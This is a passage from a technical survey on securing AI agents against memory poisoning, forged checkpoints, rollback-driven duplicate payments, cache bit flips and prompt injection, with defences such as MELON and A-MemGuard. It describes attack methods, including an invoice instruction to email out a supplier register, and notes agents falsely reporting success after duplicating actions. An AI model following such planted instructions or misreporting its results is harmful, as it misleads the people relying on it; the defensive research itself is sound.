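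Results for newer models are mixed. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) planted a false memory that an employee had administrator rights. When the claim was worded as fact, all five models in the main test wrongly granted access in 81% of cases, with or without a forged reference to an official record. When the claim was hedged with "probably", GPT-4o-mini still granted access in 40% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Stronger models were thus more careful with hedged claims, contrary to the paradox, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no better with confident ones.

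*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how often models used a poisoned memory once they had retrieved it in a relevant agent task. The rate ranged from 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3.1, with GPT-5.5 and three others at 79–83%. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were broadly susceptible when fabricated records replaced part of an agent's genuine history. None of these studies repeats the test with forged checks, but they suggest that a company shouldn't count on a better model to solve the problem, whether susceptibility rises or falls as models improve.

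### Decisions without a gate and claims without an event

PoEM protects only the decisions that someone has put under the host program's control in advance. A forged note that Marlow is exceptionally reliable can't make the agent skip the ownership check, because the host program controls that decision. In Rahman and Kim's tests, all five forged judgements of this kind failed. But the same note might lead the agent to pay Marlow early or recommend it for a larger contract, and the ledger offers no protection if the host program doesn't control those decisions.

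Adding more controlled decisions helps only where an executed check can confirm or refute the claim. "Marlow is reliable" is a judgement, and no single action would prove it. The company can sometimes replace such a judgement with a fact from an independent source, such as its list of approved suppliers. When Kwon gave three models a correct directory of access rights alongside the false memory, wrongly granted requests fell to zero. But the directory was reliable by design, so the result doesn't show what happens when the second source is also wrong.

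A broader alternative is to compare everything the agent writes with records of its tool calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) does this by having the host program issue a tagged receipt for each call and checking the agent's statements against the receipts. In a benchmark with deliberately inserted errors, the method caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened and 87.6% of misstated counts.

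Claims in live text are harder to match against a record. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) tested a similar system on 60 live runs. It caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound replies. In six of these cases the system didn't recognise the name of a tool, and in seven the agent had truthfully reported a failed attempt. PoEM avoids such errors because it compares a proposed skip with an event instead of interpreting a sentence, but its coverage is narrower.

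### What the event has to record

An agent can be wrong to skip a check even if that check really was run earlier. PoEM's formula contains only the check, its subject and a step number, which is too little information for the invoice agent to decide whether to skip the check.

The record has no field for an action's result. If the bank answered in March that the account belonged to someone else, the record would still show that the check ran, and the agent could rely on that event to skip the check in April. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026), a draft internet standard, treats the outcome of an action as something to verify separately from the trustworthiness of the system that performed it.

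Maxwell's receipts record separately whether a call ran and whether it succeeded. In 40 test calls, they correctly distinguished normal completion, an error from the tool, rejection before the call ran and a crash midway. If a dishonest tool falsely reports success, the receipt will still be valid. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives the request signs the receipt. Under that design, the bank could sign its answer, so the company would have evidence that didn't come from its own host program.

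The subject can also be too broad. If the March event names only "Hallam Print", it also covers the fraudster's new account number for Hallam, and the host program would allow the skip in the very case the check is meant to catch. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that an event authorises skips indefinitely, even if the underlying data changes, and they suggest an expiry date or a repeated check. An expiry date alone wouldn't stop a fraudulent invoice that arrives the next day.

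*EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) describes a more exact remedy for coding agents. The system stores a hash of the specific content that each check examined and withdraws the result when that content changes. The hash should cover as little as possible. In the paper's test projects, an update affected about 17 of 96 verified behaviours, but withdrawing every result that involved a changed file would have flagged about 88. For the same reason, the invoice agent's event should contain a hash of only Hallam's account details, since a hash of the whole supplier register would void every check whenever any supplier's address changed.

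A result can become outdated even if the item it describes stays the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, simulated agents that publish items such as software libraries. A library might depend on a signing key, but the notice that the key had been revoked named only the key. An agent running on GPT-6 Luna with ordinary notes published 62% of the items that had failed because of a dependency. There was no attacker, and every note had been true when the agent wrote it. When each result also listed the exact versions it depended on, the host program could withdraw the affected results, and the figure fell to 0.3%. The agent still ran 37% fewer checks than one that checked everything.

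But the list of dependencies has to be complete. When the simulated users mentioned dependencies in a separate conversation from the check, the model missed some of them, and the agent published 9.4–22.1% of the failed items. Hsu and colleagues also note that if the record omits something the check relied on, a change to the omitted item gives no warning. In the invoice agent, the code that runs the ownership check can log what it reads, so a model doesn't have to identify the dependencies.

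Put together, these remedies give an event with four more fields: a hash dᵢ of the account details, a list Dᵢ of dependencies with their versions, the result rᵢ and the time tᵢ. The tag becomes

mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ, xᵢ, dᵢ, Dᵢ, rᵢ, tᵢ, sᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

with the fields joined unambiguously, as for signed memories. The host program allows the agent to skip check S for x only if the chain is intact and some event meets all of these conditions:

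- aᵢ = S and xᵢ = x
- rᵢ = passed
- dᵢ = H(the account details in the proposed payment)
- every dependency in Dᵢ is still valid in the recorded version
- the event is no older than a limit T

If the host program can't establish one of these conditions, for example because the bank's status page is down, it should treat that condition as unmet and run the check. Hsu and colleagues likewise have a separate outcome, "unprovable", for results that nobody can currently confirm or refute.

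| What happened | Condition that prevents the skip |
|---|---|
| An April invoice gives a new account for Hallam | The hash differs |
| The bank answered in March that someone else owned the account | The result isn't "passed" |
| The bank withdraws a week of answers because of a fault | A dependency is no longer valid |
| The account changes hands and nobody tells the company | None, until the event reaches its age limit |

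The only complete solution to the last case is to ask the bank every time, so the choice of T is a trade-off between the fee and the risk.

As with signed notes, the host program has to use the copy it checked, so immediately before paying, it should hash the same account details that it passes to the payment tool. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied data that changes between check and use on 66 agent tasks. Their three countermeasures, which included rewriting prompts and monitoring the checked data, together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. Passing the checked value straight to the payment call closes this gap more directly, but it doesn't help if someone restores an old copy of the whole ledger.

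## Restoring saved checkpoints safely

Restoring an old copy of an agent's state is usually routine, not an attack, but it carries two dangers. Someone may have altered the saved data, or the data may be genuine but out of date, so that the agent resumes as if it had not yet paid Hallam. Few researchers have worked on this. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed offer any way to roll back an agent's state.

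### What a checkpoint covers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems and sorted their checkpoints into three scopes: the framework's own records, the files the agent works on, and the whole machine. They studied five systems in detail:

| System | Scope | What it saves | When it saves | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each step of the workflow | The latest or an earlier checkpoint; later steps run again |
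| CrewAI | Framework state | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | By default, after each completed task | A chosen checkpoint |
| Hermes | Workspace files | Project files | Before changing files, once a user turns this on | Files and the last turn of the conversation |
| Cline | Workspace files | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Files, task history, or both |
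| E2B | Whole machine | Disk and memory, including running programs | When the developer asks for it | A new machine in the saved state |

Even the widest checkpoint scope leaves out everything outside the agent's machine, such as the bank and the mail server. Narrower scopes leave out more. Hermes, for example, skips any file larger than 10 MB. LangGraph, Cline and E2B set no default limit on how long they keep checkpoints, so it may still be possible to restore an approval from last year.

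### When loading a checkpoint runs code

Checkpoints often contain data other than plain text, such as dates and custom objects. The framework saves each of these as the name of its type and the data needed to rebuild it. If the loader accepts any type, an attacker who alters the file can make the loader build an object that runs a command. That command has the same access as the host program, possibly including its signing keys.

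LangGraph's default code for saving and loading checkpoints had a flaw of this kind. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), an attacker who could get an application to save data as JSON might also be able to run code when the application loaded it. LangGraph normally used another format, but it switched to JSON when that format failed on certain invalid text, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025). Version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint library stopped rebuilding custom objects saved as JSON.

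Similar flaws turned up in other parts of the framework. In February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) reported one in an optional cache, and version 4.0.0 of the library turned off the unsafe format there by default. In March, GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) reported one in the usual checkpoint format. In June, GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) reported that JSON loading could still build unexpected objects, and version 4.1.1 restricted how it builds them. As a result, some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as raw data instead of the original objects, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026).

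An upgrade alone does not fix the March flaw. GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) describes a strict mode that rebuilds only types on an approved list. Without it, LangGraph still rebuilds every type and logs a warning about unfamiliar ones. A company therefore has to turn strict mode on, and even then its own loading code can bypass the list.

LangGraph's maintainers knew of no attacks using the March or June flaw. They argued that anyone able to alter stored checkpoints had usually caused a serious breach already. But researchers at the security company Check Point found an attack that did not require a prior breach. A flaw in the function that searches old checkpoints let an attacker control what the database returned, including a hostile checkpoint. The attack worked only if an application let users set the search filter and stored its checkpoints in a SQLite or Redis database. The maintainers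 have fixed this flaw too.

A message authentication code (MAC) would stop a checkpoint supplied this way, as long as the host program verifies it before the loader reads anything else. It would not have protected against the 2025 flaw, because the application saved the hostile data and would have given it a valid MAC. A restricted list of types alone doesn't protect the invoice agent, because an altered account number is ordinary text that any loader accepts. The host program therefore needs both the MAC and the list. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks, and only AutoGen AgentChat rejected tampered state with an error.

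### When every byte is genuine

Suppose a coding agent finds malware in a repository, removes it, scans the cleaned files and records that the scan passed. Something then fails, and the user restores the files from before the cleanup. The agent still has the record of the passed scan, so it releases the infected version. Nobody forged the record, but it applies only to the cleaned files.

Wu and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity, which means that the states, decisions, assumptions and effects an agent carries across a restoration fit together as they would have in one valid, uninterrupted run. Restoration can break this by producing a combination of states that could never have occurred, as with the scan. It can also restore a state that was once valid but now permits a forbidden step, such as reusing an approval for a second payment.

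The researchers describe five ways in which this happens:

- **Incomplete internal state.** The checkpoint omits something the agent needs. The host program restores the note that an invoice passed its checks, but the invoice file has changed.
- **Inconsistent checkpoint.** The checkpoint contains everything, but its parts come from different moments. The plan shows that the manager has approved, while the saved messages end before the request.
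- **External mismatch.** The outside world has changed. The manager has withdrawn the approval, or Hallam has closed the account.
- **Unbound replay.** The agent repeats a step and gets a different result. An insider could keep restoring the checkpoint until a model that screens invoices for fraud lets one through.
- **Unrecorded effect.** The agent has done something in the outside world, and the restoration removes its record of having done it. This is how Hallam gets paid twice.

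For the external mismatch, Wu and colleagues define a function Γ(s, W), which equals 1 if the decisions in the saved state s are still valid in the outside world W. If the host program saves the state at time c and restores it at time r, then

Γ(s, W_c) = 1, but possibly Γ(s, W_r) = 0

A tag on s can't reveal the difference, because s is the same in both cases.

### How often restoration breaks continuity

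To measure these failures, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of the five systems, for 1,735 executions in total. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per execution and recorded which failures occurred:

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Share of all executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
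| External mismatch | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
| Unbound replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

E2B avoids the first two failures because it captures disk and memory together. Hermes and Cline often produce inconsistent states because they can restore files without the matching part of the conversation.

These rates measure how often restoring a checkpoint was hazardous, not how often attacks succeeded, since no attacker took part. The researchers counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or change its outcome, which includes many harmless accidents. They also turned a sample of 30 failures into attacks by installing malicious instructions as an add-on, and all 30 worked. The rate of unrecorded effects was low because most tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments. An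 agent that makes payments all day would have many more chances to repeat a payment.

Wu and colleagues also demonstrated three complete attacks, none of which altered a checkpoint. On Hermes, a malicious add-on led the agent through the malware scenario, but the user had to perform the rollback that the add-on recommended. On Cline, the agent tested a mail-forwarding rule on a disposable mailbox and then switched to a real one for a harmless check, when a hostile tool caused a failure. After the user restored only the task history, the agent repeated the forwarding request, and the mail service applied it to the real mailbox, which was still selected.

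In the LangGraph attack, the workflow paid an invoice and fetched a receipt in a single step, and LangGraph saved a checkpoint only after the step was complete. The attacker controlled the receipt service and made it return an error after the payment went through. The agent then resumed from the previous checkpoint, which recorded the invoice as approved but unpaid, and paid it again.

Saving a checkpoint between the payment and the receipt would shorten the dangerous interval but not remove it. In 96 test workflows, Wu and colleagues caused a failure between an external action and saving its record. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when the record came first, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened.

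### Why the bank doesn't recognise the repeat

Banks and other services commonly detect duplicate requests by a reference number that the sender attaches to each one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *ACRFence* whether this works for a restored agent. They used Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. The agent created a reference, made a transfer, and then crashed. After restoration, it repeated the transfer with a new reference, so the bank accepted it as a new transfer. The transfer was duplicated in all 10 runs with restoration and in none of the 10 runs without it.

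Duplicate detection relies on a program sending the same request when it repeats a step. But a language model writes the request again and may change the reference, the description or the order of the details. Its output can vary even with the setting meant to make it repeatable, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word it picks.

The random reference is an extreme case, though. An ordinary program would also pay twice if it created a new random reference after a crash. Programmers avoid this by saving the reference before sending the request, so the experiment is mainly an argument against letting the model choose the reference.

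Zheng and colleagues also tested single-use approvals. An agent used a manager's approval to delete one customer's data. After a rollback, it had the approval again and no memory of having used it, so an insider could direct it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature. When the server kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. There were only two successful attempts, but the result follows from the design because using an approval doesn't change its signature.

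The proposed defence, ACRFence, would record every irreversible call outside the agent's checkpoints. After a restoration, a second model would compare each new call with that record. If the new call meant the same as a recorded one, ACRFence would return the recorded answer instead of running the call again. If the recipient or another important detail differed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. It would also warn an agent that was about to reuse a spent approval.

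Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence, so its error rate is unknown. An attacker might deceive the comparing model, and the model might also mistake one genuine invoice from Hallam for another of the same amount. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output and tool response, so that a restored agent replays its earlier decisions instead of making them again. This could make the comparison unnecessary. For a payment, the host program would have to save the model's request before sending it.

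### Records that a rollback can't reach

To detect an old checkpoint that an attacker has put back, the host program can number its checkpoints, include the number n in the tagged data, and keep the latest number N in a separate system that the attacker can't reset. It accepts a checkpoint only if

n = N

This rule would also block rollbacks that users want, so the host program needs a separate, authorised procedure that gives the restored state a new number. But a counter protects only against stale files. It would not have detected the LangGraph attack, because the agent resumed from the latest checkpoint and the numbers would have matched.

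Records of payments and used approvals must therefore stay outside the rollback, like the execution ledger described earlier. When the outcome of an action is unknown, the safe choice is to treat its permission as used. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) applies this to spending limits by counting uncertain effects against the budget during recovery. If the invoice agent crashes while paying €4,800, that sum stays unavailable until the company knows what happened. The drawback is that a payment that was never sent can tie up money or an approval until someone resolves it.

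The hash that ties a ledger entry to its account details would also work for the malware scan. The restored, infected files have a different hash, so the old scan result would no longer count. A hash wouldn't have stopped the attack on Cline, where the change was in the mail service. To prevent that attack, the forwarding request would have had to name its mailbox instead of relying on whichever one was selected. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such context-dependent references in their runs, most commonly "now" and "current state". They recommend replacing them with exact times, names and versions.

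Another approach is to delay external actions. *Cordon* (2026) collects them during a task and releases them only after a final check of the whole task. *Atomix* (2026) likewise delays irreversible actions, such as a confirmation email, until the steps before them are settled. If an agent fails early, it has less to undo. However, the host program can still crash after it releases a payment and before it receives the result, and *Atomix* doesn't claim to guarantee that every action happens exactly once after a crash.

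### Idempotency keys and requests still on their way

An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver carries out the request at most once. If the same key arrives again, the receiver returns the original result. The key must stay the same after a checkpoint is restored, so the host program should create it from fixed facts instead of having the model generate it.

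The obvious alternative is to ask the bank whether the payment went through and resend it only if it didn't. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this can't always work. Suppose a request receives no answer at time t₀, and consider two possibilities:

1. The request was lost. To complete the task, the agent must send it again, which it does within some time T.
2. The request is only delayed, and the bank carries it out at t₀ + δ. If the bank's records lag by λ and δ > T + λ, the agent sees exactly the same answers as in the first case until it resends.

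The agent therefore resends in both cases, and in the second case the bank pays twice. Waiting helps only if the bank guarantees a maximum delay.

Li measured the effect in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models. The strongest models repeated an action in 0.5% of runs when a lookup could reveal what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still on its way. Across the test conditions, letting agents attach a key to every action that changes something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. When the host program attached the keys, 99% of runs completed every action exactly once.

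Li's services were simulated and honoured every key, whereas real ones may not accept keys. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool declare that repeating a call is safe, but *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that this declaration is only advisory and supplies no key. Keys also expire. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a retry as safe only while the receiver still has a record of the key, so retrying after a long outage could be unsafe.

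### Written rules for resuming

Developers also need to know which steps a framework will repeat after a restore. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a checkpoint doesn't rerun completed work, but Khan found that version 1.15.2 reruns completed steps that have external effects. LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat recorded work after a pause for approval, but it did repeat that work when Khan killed the program partway through. A developer who had tested only the pause would have wrongly expected that payments wouldn't be repeated.

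Khan proposes six rules that any framework could state and test:

| Rule | Meaning for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The agent continues from its recorded progress |
| Effect exactly-once | It doesn't repeat a payment on the same branch of the task |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately returns to the approval step with a new answer, the agent follows that answer |
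| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save malformed state |
| Consume-once | One approval resumes the task once, and a repeated delivery has no effect |
| Recovery determinism | Identical saved records lead to the same choice of steps to skip or repeat |

The third and fifth rules can conflict when a second "approve" arrives for the same pause, because it may be an accidental repeat or a request for a new branch. Khan proves that no framework can handle both correctly if the two messages look the same, so each message has to indicate whether it is a repeat or a request for a new branch. LangGraph handled the conflict badly by saving a second, different answer but continuing with the first. If a manager had gone back and changed "approve" to "refuse", the change would have had no effect.

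Resuming the same LangGraph approval in several processes at once was another weak point. In 36 of 40 test conditions, the approved action ran once per process. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting. In ten repetitions on each of two databases, only one process ran the action each time.

Khan used formal tools to check that a reference model satisfies all six rules. The checks include a proof that isn't limited to small cases. This shows that the rules are compatible, but not that any framework follows them. The rules also apply only to the framework, not to the bank.

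### A payment interrupted after the money has left

Suppose the manager has approved Hallam's invoice and the bank has sent €4,800, but the host program crashes before it records the result. The latest checkpoint shows an approved, unpaid invoice. Whether the agent pays again depends largely on what the host program did before it sent the request:

1. **Fix the payment.** It hashes the account, amount and invoice number, and ties the manager's approval to that hash.
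2. **Create the key.** Ordinary code computes

 key = H(company ‖ invoice number ‖ approval number)

 with the fields joined unambiguously. The model has no part in this.

3. **Record the attempt.** In a ledger outside the checkpoint, it stores the exact request, reserves the approval for this key, and deducts €4,800 from the budget. Only then does it contact the bank.

After the crash, the host program verifies the checkpoint's tag and number and loads it with the restricted list of types. Before the model can act, it looks in the ledger and finds a payment that started but has no result. It then proceeds as follows:

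| Situation | What the host program does |
|---|---|
| The key is still valid and the approval stands | Resends the stored request with the same key; the bank returns the original result |
| The manager has since withdrawn the approval | Only asks the bank what happened, because resending could start a payment that never arrived |
| The key has expired, or the bank doesn't use keys | Looks for the payment in the bank's records |
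| The bank has no record of the payment | Waits out the bank's guaranteed maximum delay and checks again; without such a guarantee, asks the finance department |

Resending the payment request with the same key doesn't use the approval twice, because the approval is reserved for that one payment. If the restored model generates a different amount, the host program discards it and uses the stored request.

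A refund is a poor substitute for these steps because it can also fail or have an unclear outcome, and Hallam may already have spent the money.

Choosing among these responses doesn't require a language model. In a simulated test by Zhu and colleagues, a planning program and three simpler sets of rules each safely completed 28 of 37 recovery tasks. Some cases, like the remaining tasks, have to go to a person. The finance department should also compare the ledger with the bank statement, because the agents in Li's tests reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

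## Hardware faults, checksums and repeated computation

The protections described so far assume that the computer stores data and calculates correctly. Since the 1990s, designers of cryptographic hardware have worked on faults that break this assumption. Some of their methods, when adapted, also help against false text.

### Lessons from cryptographic hardware

Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001), in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*, an expanded version of a 1997 paper, showed that a device can give away its secret key through a single miscalculation. Their simplest example is the RSA signature. RSA uses a public number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and anyone who finds one of them can forge signatures. To save time, many devices calculate a signature in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and then combine them. If a fault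 spoils only the first half, the faulty signature Ŝ still agrees with the correct signature S modulo q. Their difference is therefore a multiple of q but not of p, and the greatest common divisor reveals the secret:

gcd(S − Ŝ, N) = q

Engineers have three standard defences against faults. An error-detecting code adds a few bits calculated from the stored data, so that the device can recalculate them later and detect a change. A device can also calculate a result twice and compare the answers, or check the result another way before releasing it. Finally, it can run three copies of a calculation and take the majority answer, which lets it continue if one copy fails.

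Repeating a calculation doesn't detect a fault in its stored input. In some identification protocols, a device keeps a random number in memory while it waits for a reply. If a bit of that number flips during the wait, the device calculates correctly from a wrong value, and a second calculation gives the same result. Boneh and colleagues therefore concluded that devices must protect their internal memory with error-detecting bits. The same reasoning applies to a language model's KV cache, which holds the numbers the model has computed for the text so far.

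### One flipped bit in a shared cache

A company's requests to a model usually begin with the same instructions. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, computes the cache for this shared opening once and stores it in blocks of 16 tokens. Every later request with the same opening reads the same physical copy, so if a bit flips in a block, they all read the corrupted value. vLLM finds each block by a hash of the text, not of the numbers computed from it, so the hash still matches after a flip.

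In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (April 2026) simulated such flips in software. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that stores each cached number in 16 bits, and tested every bit position across 2,400 trials. For 13 of the 16 positions, the output almost always remained fluent. In one example, a sentence mentioned oxygen instead of helium.

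In 120 further trials, a bit flip changed only the responses to requests that shared the damaged block. The effect didn't fade over the next 100 requests, because vLLM never rewrites a finished block.

An attacker might cause such a flip with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Researchers have done this on graphics processors with GDDR6 memory, but nobody has demonstrated it on a shared cache block that stays in memory. The attacker would also need to share the processor with the victim and get past any error correction. Common error-correcting memory repairs single flips and detects double ones, but some cloud providers leave it off by default. vLLM's maintainers declined a patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Ordinary hardware faults could cause the same damage.

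### How many changed answers are wrong

A changed answer may still be correct. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) measured how often a bit flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The study covered 188,340 draws, each pairing one flipped value with one question. The table shows the results for one of the two bit positions tested, and the results for the other were almost the same.

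| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers as a share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 0.023 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 0.060 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 0.59 |

A flip rarely changed a trivia answer, so the absolute harm to trivia was close to that for programming and about a twelfth of that for multiple-choice reasoning. Trivia still has the worst figure in the last column, presumably because a different trivia answer is usually wrong, whereas a program can be written in many correct ways.

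These figures are rough. The harm in programming came from only four problems. The trivia scoring rejected some acceptable answers, such as "Tamar River" for "Tamar", and when the researchers read the answers themselves, the share fell from 0.59 to 0.47. On MMLU-Pro, almost half of the harmed answers lacked a required closing tag, so a simple format check would have caught them.

A flip can also weaken a rule in the shared opening. The researchers instructed the model not to give medical advice, then sent it 100 requests for it. For 11 of 30 flipped values, the model refused at least one request but then made a medical claim anyway. Only two of the 100 requests led to this failure. A payment rule in the invoice agent's instructions might fail similarly.

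Both studies scored single answers, not agent runs. An agent that calls the model twenty times with the same opening would read the damaged block each time. Later steps might correct an early mistake or build on it, and neither study measured which happens more often.

### Checking the cache instead of the answers

Monitoring the model's answers won't reliably reveal a flip, because the resulting mistakes look like ordinary ones. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question with no fault present. On TriviaQA, questions with at least one wrong answer among the 16 accounted for 11% of the draws but all 204 harmful changes. On MMLU-Pro, such questions accounted for 627 of the 659 harmful changes.

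Comparing each answer with an earlier one would raise too many false alarms. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and a different batch can slightly change the model's calculations. Batch differences alone changed 11% of the programming answers, nearly as many as a bit flip did, but made none of them wrong.

The remedy from the April study is to check the cache itself. When vLLM finishes a shared block, it computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of the block's numbers. It computes the hash again each time a request needs the block. If the two hashes differ, it discards the block and recomputes it from the original text. The hash doesn't need a secret key, because an attacker who can only flip a bit in the block can't also replace the stored hash.

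In tests, the check caught all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. It had no measurable effect on the speed of the model, which produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it. However, the tests ran one request at a time on a machine whose main and graphics processors share memory. On a typical server, each check would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block between separate memories, so it would take longer.

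If a damaged block serves N requests that would otherwise get correct answers, and a share h of those answers becomes wrong, the expected number of wrong answers is h × N. At the MMLU-Pro rate, 10,000 such requests would produce about 380 wrong answers. The check limits the exposure to a single batch, so with 32 requests per batch the expected number would be about one. A flip can still do damage if it occurs after the check but before the model reads the block. The check also can't detect a fault that occurred before vLLM computed the hash, because the hash would match the wrong numbers.

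Asking the model again wouldn't help, because the second run would read the same damaged block. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) suggests generating the first token of an answer twice and comparing the results, because faults at that stage are especially damaging. This could catch a fault in one of the two calculations, but both would reuse the same context, so the comparison would presumably miss damage stored there.

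### Running the agent again without the user's request

Computing twice can help against hostile text if the two runs receive different inputs. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that once hostile text has taken over an agent, the agent's actions depend little on what the user asked for. If the agent proposes the same action in a second run without the user's request, the action probably came from something it read. Agreement between the runs therefore signals an attack, unlike in duplicated hardware calculations, where a fault shows up as disagreement.

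Suppose the finance manager asks which invoices are due this week, and one invoice contains an instruction to email the supplier register to an outside address. MELON would proceed as follows:

1. The agent reads the invoices and proposes the email.
2. The host program runs the model again on the same invoices. It replaces the manager's question with a neutral request to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
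3. The second run also proposes the email. The host program keeps every call from these second runs, because they often reach the attacker's instruction earlier than the agent does.
4. The host program compares the agent's call with the stored calls and stops the agent if it finds a close match.

An exact comparison would miss many attacks, because the two runs might choose different subject lines for the same email. MELON therefore describes each call in a short text, and an embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, φ. The host program raises an alarm if the agent's call c and any stored call h satisfy

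φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|) > 0.8

For an email, the description includes the recipient but leaves out the message.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also lowered the task completion rate when there was no attack from 80.4% to 68.0%, and roughly doubled the cost of model calls. The false-alarm rate was 9.28%, and in every case the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues regard such requests as real security risks, but a company that relies on them would have some of its work blocked.

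MELON checks only tool calls. Of 66 attacks it missed on three models, 73% succeeded through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

MELON would also be a poor defence against the invoice with a fraudulent account number in its footer, because the manager did ask for a payment and the footer changes only where the money goes. If the second run treats the invoice as information, it proposes no payment and MELON raises no alarm. If it treats the invoice as an instruction to pay, MELON would probably block genuine invoices too.

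*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditional instructions as a problem for this kind of test. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction for the agent to forward a document only if the user asks for a payment. The second run contains no request for a payment, so the instruction stays inactive.

Results on question answering also suggest that MELON doesn't transfer well to other kinds of work. *MINE* (2026) tested several defences against misleading passages hidden in documents. MELON kept the attack success rate low only by discarding text that the model needed for its answers. Accuracy fell to 9.8% on one dataset and to 0.9% on a version with longer documents.

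### Looking for agreement among memories

A host program can also compare what an agent concludes from different memories. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason separately from each memory it retrieves for a request. The system reduces each line of reasoning to a short chain of steps and discards memories whose chains differ too much from the rest. It keeps the rejected chains as "lessons", and the agent has to revise any later plan that resembles one.

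Comparing the reasoning based on different memories can reveal entries that look harmless on their own. For example, a memory that advises the agent to prioritize urgent-looking emails seems reasonable, and reasoning based on it differs from reasoning based on the other memories only when a phishing email arrives.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success rates by over 95%, with little loss on ordinary tasks. The reduction was smaller, but still over 60%, for indirect attacks in which the agent's mistakes became precedents for later decisions.

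The design assumes that only a small share of memories is malicious, and forgeries that agree with one another defeat it, as Karamchandani and colleagues point out. It also needs at least two records to compare. When Pan and colleagues adapted A-MemGuard to their benchmark, they had to skip the comparison whenever only one record was available. The invoice agent would often have only one record for a small supplier.

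Legitimate changes cause the opposite problem. After Hallam really changes banks, the one correct note conflicts with a year of old ones. A-MemGuard might discard it and store the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

### Voting over random subsets

Sharma's design, SMSR, first checks the HMAC tags on memory entries, then takes a vote across repeated runs to limit the influence of false entries that carry valid tags. The host program retrieves m candidate memories and runs the model n times, each time with k of them drawn at random. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the host program returns an answer with the most common label.

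Sharma derives a certificate, a mathematical upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. Let t be the number of poisoned entries among the m candidates. The probability that a run draws none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the worst case, every run that draws a poisoned entry gives the malicious answer. For an odd number of runs, the probability that such runs form a majority is then

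δ = Σ C(n, i) · (1 − p)ⁱ · pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = (n + 1)/2 to n

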